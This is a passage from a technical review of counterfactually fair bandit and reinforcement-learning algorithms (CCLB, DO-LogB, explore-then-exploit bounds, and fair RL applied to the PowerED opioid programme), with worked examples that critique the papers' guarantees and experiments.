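where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The number $\kappa$ measures how flat the logistic curve gets. It is 4 if every click chance is 50% and 101 if some chances are as low as 1%, where a change in the weights barely shows up in clicks.

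The last term in the violation bound comes from the penalty update. Each round adds the step size times that round's excess to the penalty, so as long as the penalty stays below its cap, the sum of the excesses is at most the final penalty divided by the step size. In the example, this quotient is $0.24/0.2 = 1.2$, which is the signed total in the table. Since the penalty can't exceed $\rho$ and the step size is $\rho/\sqrt T$, the sum is at most $\sqrt T$. The other terms cover the error in estimating rewards and gaps.

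Both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss and the average signed violation per round tend to zero. But the bounds are too loose to be informative for short runs. With $d = 4$ and $S = 5$, $\kappa$ can be as large as 150, and the middle term of the violation bound is then 60,000 before any constants, which is more than the total violation possible in 10,000 rounds.

A bigger problem is that these assumptions do not ensure that the system can learn the gaps. The proof treats the error in the counterfactual reward as shrinking at the same rate as the error in the actual reward, because both profiles belong to the same feature space. But the error in the actual reward shrinks because the system keeps seeing responses from users with such profiles, and nothing makes it collect responses from users who resemble the counterfactual profile. Huh and colleagues construct a case that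 meets all the assumptions and in which every algorithm's regret or violation grows in proportion to $T$, even if fair rounds earn credit. The theorem therefore cannot hold as stated, and CCLB needs an additional condition on how varied the data are.

### Tightening the threshold

Chen and colleagues also propose a stricter version, $\epsilon$-CCLB, which behaves as if the threshold were $\tau - \epsilon$. It adds $\epsilon$ to the excess in both the score and the penalty update, where $\epsilon$ must be smaller than the margin $\xi$. The violation bound becomes

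$$V = \tilde O\big(dS\sqrt T + d^2S^2\kappa + (1+\epsilon)^2\sqrt T\big) - \epsilon T.$$

For large $T$ the subtracted term outweighs the rest, and the paper describes the result as zero cumulative violation. The subtraction is only valid for the signed total, where every round with a gap below the threshold $\tau$ counts as negative. Zero violation means the average gap is at most $\tau$, so the system may still show unfair items.

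With a tightening of $\epsilon = 0.05$ in the example with U and F, each showing of U raises the penalty by 0.07 and each showing of F lowers it by 0.01, so the cycle becomes one U and seven F. After 10,000 rounds the signed total is about $-500$, which counts as zero violation. The system has still shown U about 1,250 times, half as many as without tightening, and the positive total is about 375.

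Tightening the threshold also lowers reward. In the example, the average falls from 0.625 to 0.6125, a loss of about 125 clicks over the run. The regret bound for $\epsilon$-CCLB omits this loss because it compares the algorithm with the best policy under the tightened threshold. A separate result in the paper bounds the loss by $\epsilon T/\xi$, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds if $\epsilon$ is fixed. The total loss keeps its $\sqrt T$ rate only if the designer makes $\epsilon$ smaller for longer runs, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

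The smallest $\epsilon$ that gives zero violation shrinks at about that rate, but it starts out very large. With $d = 4$, $S = 5$ and $\kappa = 150$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it drops below a margin of 0.1 only after roughly 800,000 rounds.

### The experiment with 20 items

Chen and colleagues tested CCLB on simulated data. Each user has a binary protected attribute, a confounder, and a mediator whose spread depends on both. In every round the system chooses among 20 items, each described by one randomly drawn number, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. The threshold is $\tau = 0.2$, and the tightened version uses $\epsilon = 0.14$. Runs last up to 10,000 rounds.

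The simulation redraws each round until at least 12 of the 20 items are fair. This makes the task easier, since random picks would be fair at least 60% of the time. It also excludes users with few fair items, who are the most likely to violate Slater's condition.

The paper compares its method with GLM-UCB, an older upper confidence bound method for a broad class of reward curves, and OFULog+, a recent one designed for logistic rewards. Neither has a fairness rule. Besides regret and total violation, the paper reports a penalised regret that counts the reward from any unfair item as zero. Fair rounds cannot offset unfair ones in this measure, as they can in the signed total, so it is better evidence about individual users.

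CCLB had much lower penalised regret than OFULog+ and GLM-UCB, and the gap widened over longer runs. The penalised regret of both competitors grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. On ordinary regret, OFULog+ beat CCLB because it could choose unfair items with high rewards. GLM-UCB was slow to find good items of any kind.

The results for the tightened version are less clear. It had higher regret than plain CCLB, as expected, but also slightly higher total violation, which tightening is meant to reduce. However, its penalised regret was lower in the longer runs and hardly grew between rounds 6,000 and 10,000. Almost every choice in that period was therefore fair and nearly as good as the best fair item, so most of the violations probably came earlier.

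Additional tests varied $\epsilon$ and $\tau$. With $\tau$ fixed at 0.16, raising $\epsilon$ increased regret and reduced violation until $\epsilon$ reached 0.16, where violation became high. At that setting an item passes only if its gap is exactly zero, so in practice no item passes. Total violation did not rise or fall steadily with $\tau$. It was close to zero at $\tau = 0.86$, where almost any item passes, and also fairly small at the strict threshold of $\tau = 0.06$. Chen and colleagues attribute the small violation at 0.06 to the penalty, which rises in almost every round and makes the system cautious.

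### Separate limits for each causal path

The 2026 algorithm by Chen and colleagues, which Huh and colleagues call DO-LogB, replaces the single gap with the separate limits on direct, indirect and spurious effects described earlier. Chen and colleagues prove that regret and total violation both grow more slowly than $T$, in a version for logistic rewards and in one that assumes no particular reward curve.

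DO-LogB does not need Slater's condition. This matters more with several constraints, because the condition would require a single policy to stay below all the limits by some margin. It also matters with one constraint. If F's gap were exactly 0.2 in the earlier example, F would still be fair, but the margin would be zero and no finite cap on CCLB's penalty would satisfy the theorem.

The logistic version, DO-LogB, also needs much less computation. CCLB refits its weights to the whole history in every round, so a run of 10,000 rounds processes about 50 million records, and a run of a million rounds about 500 billion. DO-LogB uses online mirror descent, which adjusts the current estimate using the newest response and a running summary of the earlier ones. The work per round stays the same however long the system has been running, which a recommender with millions of users would need.

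Instead of Slater's condition, DO-LogB relies on forced exploration and a diversity assumption, both of which Huh and colleagues describe. In forced exploration, the system shows items in some rounds to gather data, whether or not they look rewarding or fair. The diversity assumption is that, for each item separately, the features vary in every direction across the users who arrive. Together they fix the gap in CCLB's proof, since the system then collects the data it needs to estimate the counterfactual reward.

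The diversity assumption is strong because it must hold for each item separately. Suppose the features include an article's length and price. Both are fixed for any one article, so clicks on that article cannot separate the weight on length from the weight on price, however many users see it, and the assumption fails. Data from several articles with different lengths and prices would separate the two weights. Most recommenders describe items with features like these, so the theorem would not cover them unless they used different features. Huh and colleagues replace the assumption with a weaker one that pools the data across items.

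How much the path constraints increase regret is less certain. *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making*, an abstract that appears to describe the same work under another title, claims a nearly optimal regret bound whose leading term is similar to that of a logistic bandit with no fairness rule. The final abstract claims only that regret grows more slowly than $T$.

### An outside comparison

Huh and colleagues compared two of their own methods, which set aside rounds for random exploration, with CCLB and DO-LogB. They ran two simulations of 10,000 rounds, ten times each, and counted positive violations. The first simulation adapted the 20-item experiment, with a threshold of 0.001 and 18 items that were fair on average. The second had five items, three of which were fair on average, and a threshold of 0.05. In both, the new methods had lower positive violation and penalised regret than CCLB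 and DO-LogB. Some of the competing algorithms had negative regret because they chose unfair items with high rewards, as in the example with U and F.

The settings put CCLB at a disadvantage. Its penalty was capped at 10, but the theorem requires at least $2/\tau$, which is 40 in the five-item simulation and 2,000 in the 20-item one. An item whose gap exceeds the threshold by 0.01 therefore loses at most 0.1 from its score, so the system will still show it if its reward is enough higher. CCLB also used a multiplier of 2 on the confidence radius, compared with 0.25 for DO-LogB and 0.01 for the new methods. A smaller multiplier means less optimism about items with little data.

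The comparison ran DO-LogB with 100 rounds of initial exploration and a single limit on the total gap instead of its path constraints, so it does not test the feature that distinguishes DO-LogB from CCLB. The results support the concern about signed violation, but they are weak evidence about how well either algorithm would do with the settings its theory calls for.

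## How much exploration a fairness guarantee needs

CCLB and DO-LogB estimate what users would have clicked under another value of the protected attribute, using only clicks made under their actual value. Huh and colleagues study when those clicks contain enough information for this estimate, and how much any algorithm must lose to collect it. They score an algorithm by its joint loss, the sum of its regret against the fair oracle and its positive violation.

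### Two worlds with identical clicks

In their first example, no amount of data helps. It has two items, a threshold of $\tau = 1/8$, and users who all have the same profile. They click item 1 three-quarters of the time and item 2 half the time. Item 2 is fair, because its features are the same under either attribute value. Item 1 might or might not be fair. In world A, the users would have clicked it just as often under the other attribute value, so its gap is 0. In world B, they would have clicked it only one time in eight, so its gap is $5/8$.

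A platform that has only ever served women is in this position. In the logistic model, item 1 has features $(1/2, 0)$ for the actual user and $(1/2, 1/2)$ for the counterfactual one. The first weight is $2\log 3$ in both worlds, which gives the actual user a click rate of $3/4$. The second weight is 0 in world A and $-2\log 21$ in world B, where it lowers the counterfactual click rate from $3/4$ to $1/8$. The second feature is zero for every real user, so the second weight never affects a click.

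Each showing has these costs:

| | Show item 1 | Show item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World A (item 1 is fair) | none | regret 1/4 |
| World B (item 1 is unfair) | violation 1/2, regret $-1/4$ | none |

Let $m$ be the expected number of times a policy shows item 1 in $T$ rounds. The clicks look the same in both worlds, and the policy has no other information, so $m$ is the same in both. Its regret in world A is $(T-m)/4$, and its violation in world B is $m/2$. If $m$ is at most $T/3$, the regret is at least $T/6$. If $m$ is at least $T/3$, the violation is at least $T/6$. So every policy loses at least a sixth of a click per round, in regret or in violation, in one of the two worlds. A policy that shows item 1 in a third of rounds achieves this minimum. The joint loss is smaller, because the extra clicks in world B offset half the violation, but it is at least $T/8$ in one world.

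A designer who cares only about fairness can avoid ever violating the threshold by always showing item 2, but this policy loses a quarter of a click per round if world A is the real one. The result therefore rules out achieving low regret and low violation together, but not achieving low violation alone.

### Coverage

To exclude such cases, Huh and colleagues assume coverage, meaning that the observed profiles vary in every direction. Let $X$ be a randomly arriving user and $a$ an item drawn with equal probabilities. The condition is that the matrix

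$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X,a)\,f(X,a)^\top\big]$$

has a smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_0^2$ above zero. The eigenvalue is zero if some combination of the weights never affects a click. In the two-world example, $\Sigma$ has $1/8$ in the entry for the first feature and zeros everywhere else, so the condition fails.

Designers can check coverage before launch because it depends on the users' profiles and the items, not on clicks. Coverage is also a weaker assumption than the diversity that DO-LogB requires.

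Coverage is still a stronger condition than necessary. Suppose the features are a constant 1, an indicator for men and an indicator for women. The two indicators always add up to the constant, so $\Sigma$ has a zero eigenvalue. This is harmless because the redundant direction affects neither the clicks nor the gaps, and the designer can drop a column. A lack of data in some direction matters only when a gap depends on that direction.

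### How hard the gaps are to estimate

When coverage holds, the gaps can still be slow to learn. Huh and colleagues measure the difficulty with a number they write as $V_\star$. Let $r$ be a user's true click rate on an item and $r'$ the counterfactual rate. Define

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[r(1-r)\,f f^\top\big], \qquad q_r = r(1-r)\,f(x,a), \qquad q_\Delta = q_r - r'(1-r')\,f(x',a).$$

The matrix $I$ measures how much one round of random exploration teaches about each weight. The vectors $q_r$ and $q_\Delta$ describe how the reward and the gap change when the weights change. Then

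$$V_\star = \max_{x,a}\, \max\big\{q_r^\top I^{-1} q_r,\; q_\Delta^\top I^{-1} q_\Delta\big\}.$$

After $n$ rounds of random exploration, the standard error of the hardest estimate is about $\sqrt{V_\star/n}$.

For example, if men and women both click a single item half the time, and each group has its own weight, the formula reduces to $V_\star = 0.25/p + 0.25/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of women.

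| Share of women | $V_\star$ | Standard error of the gap after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.017 |
| 2% | 12.8 | 0.036 |
| 0 | infinite | never shrinks |

The last row repeats the two-world example. With 20 items, each with its own pair of weights, random exploration would show each item a twentieth of the time and $V_\star$ would be 20 times larger. Models that share weights across items avoid much of this increase.

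### Why the loss grows as $T^{2/3}$

Huh and colleagues prove that even with coverage, no algorithm can guarantee that joint loss grows as slowly as $\sqrt T$, the rate for ordinary bandits. Their proof uses three items and two possible worlds.

| Item | Reward | Is it fair? | Do its clicks distinguish the worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | highest | only in world A | no |
| Safe | slightly lower | always | no |
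| Probe | much lower | always | yes |

A system can learn whether the popular item is fair only by showing the probe, which loses at least 0.17 per showing. Let $\alpha$ scale both the amount by which the popular item exceeds the threshold in world B and the amount by which the safe item earns less than the popular one. Telling the worlds apart takes about $V_\star/\alpha^2$ showings of the probe, since a difference half as large needs four times the data. A system that does not find out has to guess, and a wrong guess either exceeds the threshold or loses reward by about $\alpha$ in every round.

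Here are the two costs for a million rounds and $V_\star = 1$, ignoring constants:

| $\alpha$ | Cost of finding out, $V_\star/\alpha^2$ | Cost of guessing, $\alpha T$ | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Large unfairness can be detected with little exploration, and very small unfairness causes little loss even if it is ignored. The worst case is $\alpha = (V_\star/T)^{1/3}$, where detecting the unfairness and ignoring it cause the same loss, $V_\star^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

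In an ordinary bandit, showing a doubtful item provides evidence about that item. Each showing loses only $\alpha$, and resolving the doubt takes about $1/\alpha^2$ showings, so the total loss is about $1/\alpha^2 \times \alpha = 1/\alpha$. This equals the loss from guessing when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt T$, which gives a loss of $\sqrt T$. Adapting exploration to earlier results can't achieve that rate here, because the informative item is a bad one no matter when the system shows it.

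Huh and colleagues build a harder version with $K$ items and $d$ features, where many items are popular but exactly one of the popular items is fair. The loss then grows as $(V_\star \min\{\log K, d\})^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. For 1,000 items and 50 features, the extra factor $(\min\{\log K, d\})^{1/3}$ is about 1.9.

These are worst cases, and a recommender could do better if its popular items revealed their own gaps. The construction also violates DO-LogB's assumption, because the popular item has the same features for every user. So the result leaves open whether a loss of order $\sqrt T$ is possible when every item gives information about every weight.

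### Explore, then exploit

Huh and colleagues give two algorithms whose loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The simpler one has a fixed exploration period of $m$ rounds:

1. For the first $m$ rounds, show each user an item chosen at random with equal probabilities.
2. Fit the logistic weights to those $m$ responses.
3. For each later user, compute a range for the reward and the gap of every item.
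4. Keep every item whose gap range overlaps the permitted range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$.
5. Show the kept item with the highest upper bound on its reward.

If all the ranges contain the true values, the best fair item always survives step 4. The regret in a round is then at most the width of the chosen item's reward range. The violation is at most the width of its gap range, because that range contains both the true gap and some permitted value. With high probability,

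$$\max\{R_T, V_T\} \le m + 1024\,T\sqrt{\frac{V_\star\,\ell}{m}},$$

where $R_T$ is the regret, $V_T$ is the violation, and $\ell$ is a confidence factor that grows with the logarithm of $T$. The first term is the cost of exploring and the second is the cost of the remaining errors.

Step 4 reverses F-UCB's screen. With the earlier items P, Q and R and $\tau = 0.2$, the rules give:

| Item | Upper bound on reward | Gap range | F-UCB | Explore, then exploit |
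|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.35 | rejects | drops |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.15 | shows | keeps |
| R | 0.65 | $-0.28$ to 0.32 | rejects | shows |

The risk of showing R is limited because its gap can exceed the threshold by at most 0.12. But the fixed-length algorithm never refits its weights after exploring, so if R's true gap is 0.3, it will show R to every such user for the rest of the run and exceed the threshold by 0.1 each time.

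The adaptive algorithm handles this more carefully and doesn't need to know $V_\star$. It begins with $n_0$ rounds of random exploration. When a user arrives, it finds the widest reward or gap range across all items for that user. If the width is at most $n/T$, where $n$ is the number of exploration responses so far, it continues with steps 4 and 5. Otherwise it shows a random item, discards the response, explores until $n$ has doubled, and refits. Keeping the responses of users who trigger exploration would over-represent users with wide ranges.

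Suppose $T = 10{,}000$, and R's range, which is 0.60 wide, comes from the first 100 exploration rounds. If the width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the test goes as follows:

| Exploration responses $n$ | Widest range | Limit $n/T$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.01 | explore |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.02 | explore |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.04 | explore |
| 800 | 0.21 | 0.08 | explore |
| 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.16 | exploit |

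By then, R's gap is known to within 0.075. If the estimate is still 0.02, R is certainly fair. If the true gap is 0.3, the system will almost certainly have ruled R out. Settling the question takes 1,600 rounds of random items. About 500 of the last 1,500 show P, even to users for whom the system has already ruled P out, because exploration draws from all the items.

### When the bound becomes informative

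Regret and violation cannot exceed $T$, so the bound for the fixed-length algorithm is informative only when it is below $T$. The best choice of $m$ makes it

$$3\left(\frac{1024^2\,V_\star\,\ell\,T^2}{4}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is below $T$ only if $T$ exceeds about 7.1 million times $V_\star\ell$. The five-item simulation from the comparison with CCLB and DO-LogB has ten features. At 95% confidence and with $V_\star = 2.58$, the lowest value in that simulation, $\ell$ is about 47 and the bound becomes informative after roughly 850 million rounds. With $V_\star = 7.29$, it takes about 2.5 billion.

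The prescribed exploration at the start is also very long. Its length depends on $\kappa$, the flatness of the logistic curve, and on the coverage constant $\sigma_0^2$, which the designer must both know. For the version of the simulation with $V_\star = 7.29$, the formula requires at least 10 million rounds of random items, but the run lasts only 10,000 rounds. The adaptive algorithm is designed to explore throughout in that case, so with its theoretical settings it would have shown random items in every round.

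The lower bound is loose too. For the simplest version of the three-item construction, it guarantees a loss of only about 230 clicks over a million rounds, while the upper bound is several million. The two bounds grow at the same rate as runs get longer, which is what the theory was meant to establish, but they give almost no guidance on how many rounds a particular platform should spend exploring.

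### What the simulations tested

Huh and colleagues used much smaller settings in their simulations, where both algorithms began with 100 rounds of exploration. The theory sets each range at $11\sqrt\ell$ standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 59 for this run, but the simulations used 0.01, roughly 6,000 times less. A range that narrow contains the true value less than 1% of the time, so the algorithms were in effect acting on their best estimates alone. With this setting, the adaptive algorithm's width test would pass after about 100 or 200 rounds of exploration.

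The fixed-length algorithm also had the advantage of setting its exploration period using the true weights and the profiles of all future users. No real system has this information, so the algorithm is a benchmark and only the adaptive algorithm is usable. In the five-item simulation, the fixed-length algorithm's exploration period would have been between 900 and 1,900 rounds.

The two algorithms outperformed CCLB and DO-LogB, which is evidence that a short period of random exploration works well in these simulations. The simulations don't test the guarantee, because they never used the ranges it covers.

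Further runs of the five-item simulation varied $V_\star$ using a feature that had no effect on clicks and varied much less among real profiles than among counterfactual ones. Shrinking its variation among real profiles in three steps raised $V_\star$ from 2.58 to 3.25, 7.29 and 21.52 without changing the rewards or which items were fair. The fixed-length algorithm's violation and penalised regret rose with $V_\star$, as the theory predicts. The adaptive algorithm's violation and penalised regret were also larger at the highest $V_\star$.

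The 20-item simulation used six thresholds from 0.00025 to 0.01, and one of the two new algorithms had the lowest penalised regret at every threshold. But like the experiment it adapts, the simulation kept only users with at least 12 fair items. At thresholds this strict, these are mostly users for whom the protected attribute hardly matters. Each threshold also selects a different mix of users, so the effect of the threshold $\tau$ is hard to separate from the effect of user selection.

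### Finding a fair policy before launch

A platform can also explore before it commits to a policy. In *Identifying Best Fair Intervention*, Gao and Feng consider an advertising marketplace that has a fixed budget for testing $K$ candidate click-prediction algorithms and must then choose one. It wants the algorithm with the highest revenue among those whose revenue would not change much if users' gender were different.

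The method uses importance sampling to evaluate one algorithm on data collected by another. It gives more weight to records that the evaluated algorithm would have produced more often. Suppose the current algorithm shows a premium advertisement to half of users and a candidate would show it to 80%. Each record with the premium advertisement gets a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each other record gets $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. If the premium advertisement earns 1 and the other earns 0.5, the candidate's estimated revenue is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ per user.

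A similar weight gives the counterfactual reward. Suppose 20% of women and 60% of men search for tools, and gender affects nothing else directly. Women's records with a tool search get a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and their other records get $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. If a tool search has a reward of 1 and any other search has a reward of 0.5, women's average reward is 0.6 and would have been 0.8 had they been men, a gap of 0.2.

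This requires the platform to know how each candidate responds to its inputs, and how gender affects each variable it directly influences. Gao and Feng also assume that gender has no causes in the graph. Under these assumptions, women's average counterfactual revenue always equals men's average actual revenue, as with the 0.8 in the example. The criterion therefore amounts to comparing the two groups' averages and has the same weakness as other group-level criteria.

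Very large weights make the estimates unstable, so the method discards records whose weights exceed a limit. If women never searched for tools, there would be no records to reweight, and Gao and Feng assume this doesn't happen. They also let the platform pay for volunteers of a chosen gender, which would help when a group is rare among its users.

The algorithm, constraint successive rejection, works in phases. In phase $l$, it allows a margin of $3/2^l$ for error in each gap and $5/2^l$ for error in revenue. It certifies a candidate as fair if the gap plus the gap margin is within the threshold. It eliminates a candidate if the gap exceeds the threshold by more than the gap margin, or if its revenue is clearly below that of the best certified candidate. Given the ranges for P, Q and R, it would certify Q, eliminate P and keep testing R. With a threshold of 0.2, it cannot certify anything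 before phase 4, when the gap margin falls to 0.19.

The probability of choosing the wrong candidate falls exponentially with the number of samples, up to a logarithmic factor. If no candidate is fair, the algorithm reports this with probability approaching 1. These rates are compatible with the $T^{2/3}$ result because they cover only the final choice, not what users lose during testing.

Gao and Feng compared the method with a two-stage baseline that uses half its samples to find the fair candidates and the other half to find the best of them. There were 30 candidates, and only $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ samples could come from algorithms not yet in use. The version of the method that pools data across phases made the fewest errors both when the threshold ruled out 8 candidates and when a threshold of 0.03 left only 9 fair ones, though every method often chose wrongly in the second case. Without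 a fairness constraint, the baseline did equally well.

Another experiment used HEPAR-II, a 70-variable causal network of liver disorders, with sex as the protected attribute, fibrosis as the algorithm's output and carcinoma as the reward. The method needed data on only 6 of the variables and again made the fewest errors. The samples came from the network, so the distributions the platform has to know were exactly right. On a real marketplace, the platform would have to estimate how gender affects searches, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the gap.

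## Fairness when the same user returns

The bandit methods described so far treat each round as a fresh draw from the pool of users, so they assume that recommendations have no effect on later profiles. But most users return, and their profiles then include their responses to earlier recommendations.

On the invented job platform, men start with two more past clicks than women with the same interest. Suppose the platform shows the engineering advertisement to anyone with at least four past clicks, and that seeing it adds one click a year. A woman and a man with interest 3 start with three and five clicks. He sees the advertisement and she does not, so a year later he has six clicks and she still has three. The difference grows by one click every year. The system still passes any check that switches only gender and leaves past clicks unchanged, because it chooses who sees the advertisement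 by clicks alone.

Wang and colleagues extend their item-based definition for bandits to returning users. They use reinforcement learning, the study of sequences of decisions where each decision affects the next situation. At visit $t$ the system observes the user's profile $x_t$, shows item $a_t$ and receives reward $r_t$. The next profile depends on $x_t$, $a_t$, the protected attribute $s$ and noise. The goal is to maximize total reward over all visits, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

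### Holding past recommendations fixed

Let $h_t$ be everything the system has recorded about a user by visit $t$: the attribute, the profiles, the items shown and the rewards. Let $h_t^{s'}$ be the record the same user would have had with attribute value $s'$, given the same noise and the same past items. The policy is counterfactually fair at visit $t$ if

$$P(a_t = a \mid h_t^{s'}) = P(a_t = a \mid h_t) \quad \text{for every item } a \text{ and every other value } s'.$$

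A fair policy has to satisfy this at every visit.

Wang and colleagues hold the past items fixed because nobody can undo those recommendations, and because letting them change with the attribute would make the fairness assessment of today's policy depend on how the previous system chose items.

Holding past advertisements fixed limits the unfairness that the definition can correct. Suppose men's two extra clicks came entirely from the extra advertisements that the old platform showed them. If the woman with three clicks had been a man and had seen the same advertisements, she would still have had three clicks. The definition therefore allows the platform to keep showing her the general advertisement while a man with the same interest and five clicks sees the engineering one. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter version, which also requires the decision to stay the same for any sequence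 of past items the user might have seen. It would correct this case, but it discards information about what the user actually saw, which lowers the highest reward the platform can achieve.

The weaker definition is enough for users who have only received recommendations from a fair policy. Each item they were shown had the same probability under either attribute value, so holding those items fixed doesn't hide any unequal treatment. The difference between the two definitions matters for users who joined under an older system that may have been unfair.

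### Rebuilding the other history

Before any learning takes place, the method uses records of past visits to estimate the profile each user would have had under every attribute value. It then gives all these profiles to an ordinary learning algorithm.

For the first visit, the method makes the group-average adjustment described earlier for bandits. Suppose the profile is a single activity score that averages 5 for women and 7 for men. A woman with a score of 6 is 1 above her group's average, so she would have scored $6 - 5 + 7 = 8$ as a man.

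At later visits, the expected score depends on the previous score and the item shown, so the method first fits a model $\hat\mu(x, a, s)$ of the average next profile. It then computes

$$\hat x_t^{s'} = x_t - \hat\mu(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s) + \hat\mu(\hat x_{t-1}^{s'}, a_{t-1}, s').$$

The first two terms give the residual, the part of the new profile that the model did not predict. The last term is the model's prediction for the user's counterfactual version, given that version's previous profile.

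Suppose that after the item she saw, the next score is on average half the current score plus 3 for women, and half the current score plus 4 for men. The woman scored 6 at the first visit, so the model predicts $6/2 + 3 = 6$ for the second. She scores 7, so the residual is 1. Her male version had 8 at the first visit, so the model predicts $8/2 + 4 = 8$ for him, and adding the residual gives 9. Her new input to the policy is the pair $(7, 9)$. A man who actually scored 8 and then 9 after the same item gets the same pair, so the policy cannot treat the two differently.

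The calculation has to run visit by visit. Starting the male version from her actual first score of 6 would have given $6/2 + 4 + 1 = 8$, which leaves out the part of the difference that carried over from the first visit.

Rewards go through the same steps. The learning algorithm receives the average of a user's rebuilt rewards, weighted by each group's share of the population, and uses this average to find the fair policy with the highest total reward. Fairness itself does not require the averaging, since a policy that sees only rebuilt profiles is fair whatever rewards it was trained on.

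Wang and colleagues then use fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that learns from stored data. It starts with a rough guess at each action's long-run reward for each profile, then repeatedly refits that guess to the reward received plus the estimated value of the best action at the next visit. They prove that if users respond by the same rules at every visit, the best fair policy needs only the current set of rebuilt profiles, so the algorithm can pool data from all visits.

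A platform that uses this policy has to store each user's rebuilt profiles between visits, as well as their protected attribute.

### What has to be true

The method assumes additive noise, so a user's residual would have been the same under another attribute value. The woman who scored 1 above expectation would also have scored 1 above expectation as a man. Clicks violate this assumption because they are either 0 or 1. If a woman clicked at her last visit, and women click 30% of the time and men 50%, the formula predicts that she would have clicked $1 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2$ times as a man.

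A further assumption is that no unrecorded factor influences both the item shown and what happens afterwards. In the opioid programme that motivated the work, this assumption holds by design, because the algorithm that chose the calls used only recorded data. A recommender would violate it if, for example, editors promoted cycling videos by hand during a big race that also made people more interested in cycling. The model would then attribute the effect of the race to the videos.

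The theory also assumes that the stored data vary in every direction the learner uses, which is similar to the coverage condition for bandits. Under these assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks as the estimates of the rebuilt profiles and the learned values improve.

### Simulations and the opioid study

To score a policy, Wang and colleagues calculate how often its decision would differ between two attribute values, averaged over all users and visits. A score of 0 is perfectly fair, and 0.4 means that 40% of decisions would change. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 people and ten decisions each, their method's score fell as the sample grew. Policies that used all the data, or all of it except the attribute, stayed highly unfair.

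Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present *PyCFRL*, a software library that implements the method, and give figures for one simulated dataset of 500 people, with two possible actions at each of ten steps.

| Policy | Total reward | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $-1.444$ | 0 |
| All data, including the attribute | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| Attribute deleted | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Rebuilt profiles | 7.358 | 0.042 |

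Deleting the attribute did not reduce unfairness here. Rebuilding the profiles removed about nine-tenths of it but lost about an eighth of the reward gained over random choice. Some unfairness remained because the method has to estimate how profiles change between steps.

The main real data come from PowerED, the opioid programme. The original study, *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), used records of 2,439 weekly interactions with 228 patients discharged from two emergency departments. Wang and colleagues analysed 207 patients over 12 weeks. The profile consists of two weekly scores, one for pain and one for how much pain interferes with daily life. The reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported score for risky use of opioid medication. Wang and colleagues treated education, age, sex and ethnicity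 in turn as the protected attribute and averaged over ten runs.

| Unfairness score | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, including the attribute | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Attribute deleted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rebuilt profiles | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The policy with all the data tended to give more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method greatly improved fair access to human counsellors. The improvement is large compared with the first row but small compared with the second, which is the better baseline because the algorithm in the actual trial did not use these attributes. For ethnicity, the attribute behind the worry about under-reported pain, about one decision in six would still change.

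The results also cannot show how much reward a fair policy gives up, because choosing calls at random did nearly as well as learning. Total reward was between 56.5 and 57.3 for every policy, including random choice, and the differences between the learned policies were within the variation from run to run.

### Matching ranks instead of residuals

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), by largely the same team, replaces the additive-noise assumption with a weaker one. Each part of the profile need only depend on a single noise variable and always rise with it. Under this assumption, a user would have the same rank among similar members of another group as they have in their own.

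The method matches percentiles, whereas the earlier one adds residuals. Suppose women's scores have a bell-shaped distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and men's have mean 7 and standard deviation 2. A woman with a score of 6 is at the 84th percentile for women. The 84th percentile for men is 9, so her male version scores 9, compared with 8 under the additive method. At later visits, the method compares each user with others who had the same previous profile and saw the same item. For the counterfactual version, it again uses that version's own previous profile.

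The assumption fits a reported pain score, where the noise is the patient's actual pain and more pain leads to a higher report in every group. It fails when the same hidden factor raises scores in one group and lowers them in another. The data generally cannot show whether it holds. In Silva's example, the correlation between a person's scores under two attribute values was unknowable, and the new method in effect assumes that this correlation is perfect. The assumption also fails for clicks, because a variable with only two values cannot rise every time the noise does.

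In a simulation with non-additive noise, 1,000 people and 20 decisions per person, the new method had an unfairness score of 0.038. In a simulation with additive noise, it scored 0.011. The additive method was less fair and less stable than the new method in the non-additive simulation, and about as good in the additive one. The new method needs a fairly fine grid of percentiles. With 500 people in the non-additive simulation, it scored 0.085 with nine percentiles and 0.044 with 99. In simulations that broke its assumptions, it was still among the fairest methods apart from random choice, though in some cases its unfairness score rose as the violation grew.

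On the 207 PowerED patients, averaged over 50 runs, the scores were:

| Unfairness score | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Additive method | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Percentile matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Percentile matching did much better for ethnicity and somewhat better for education. For sex, deleting the attribute worked best, probably because sex has so little influence on the pain scores that rebuilding them mostly added estimation error.

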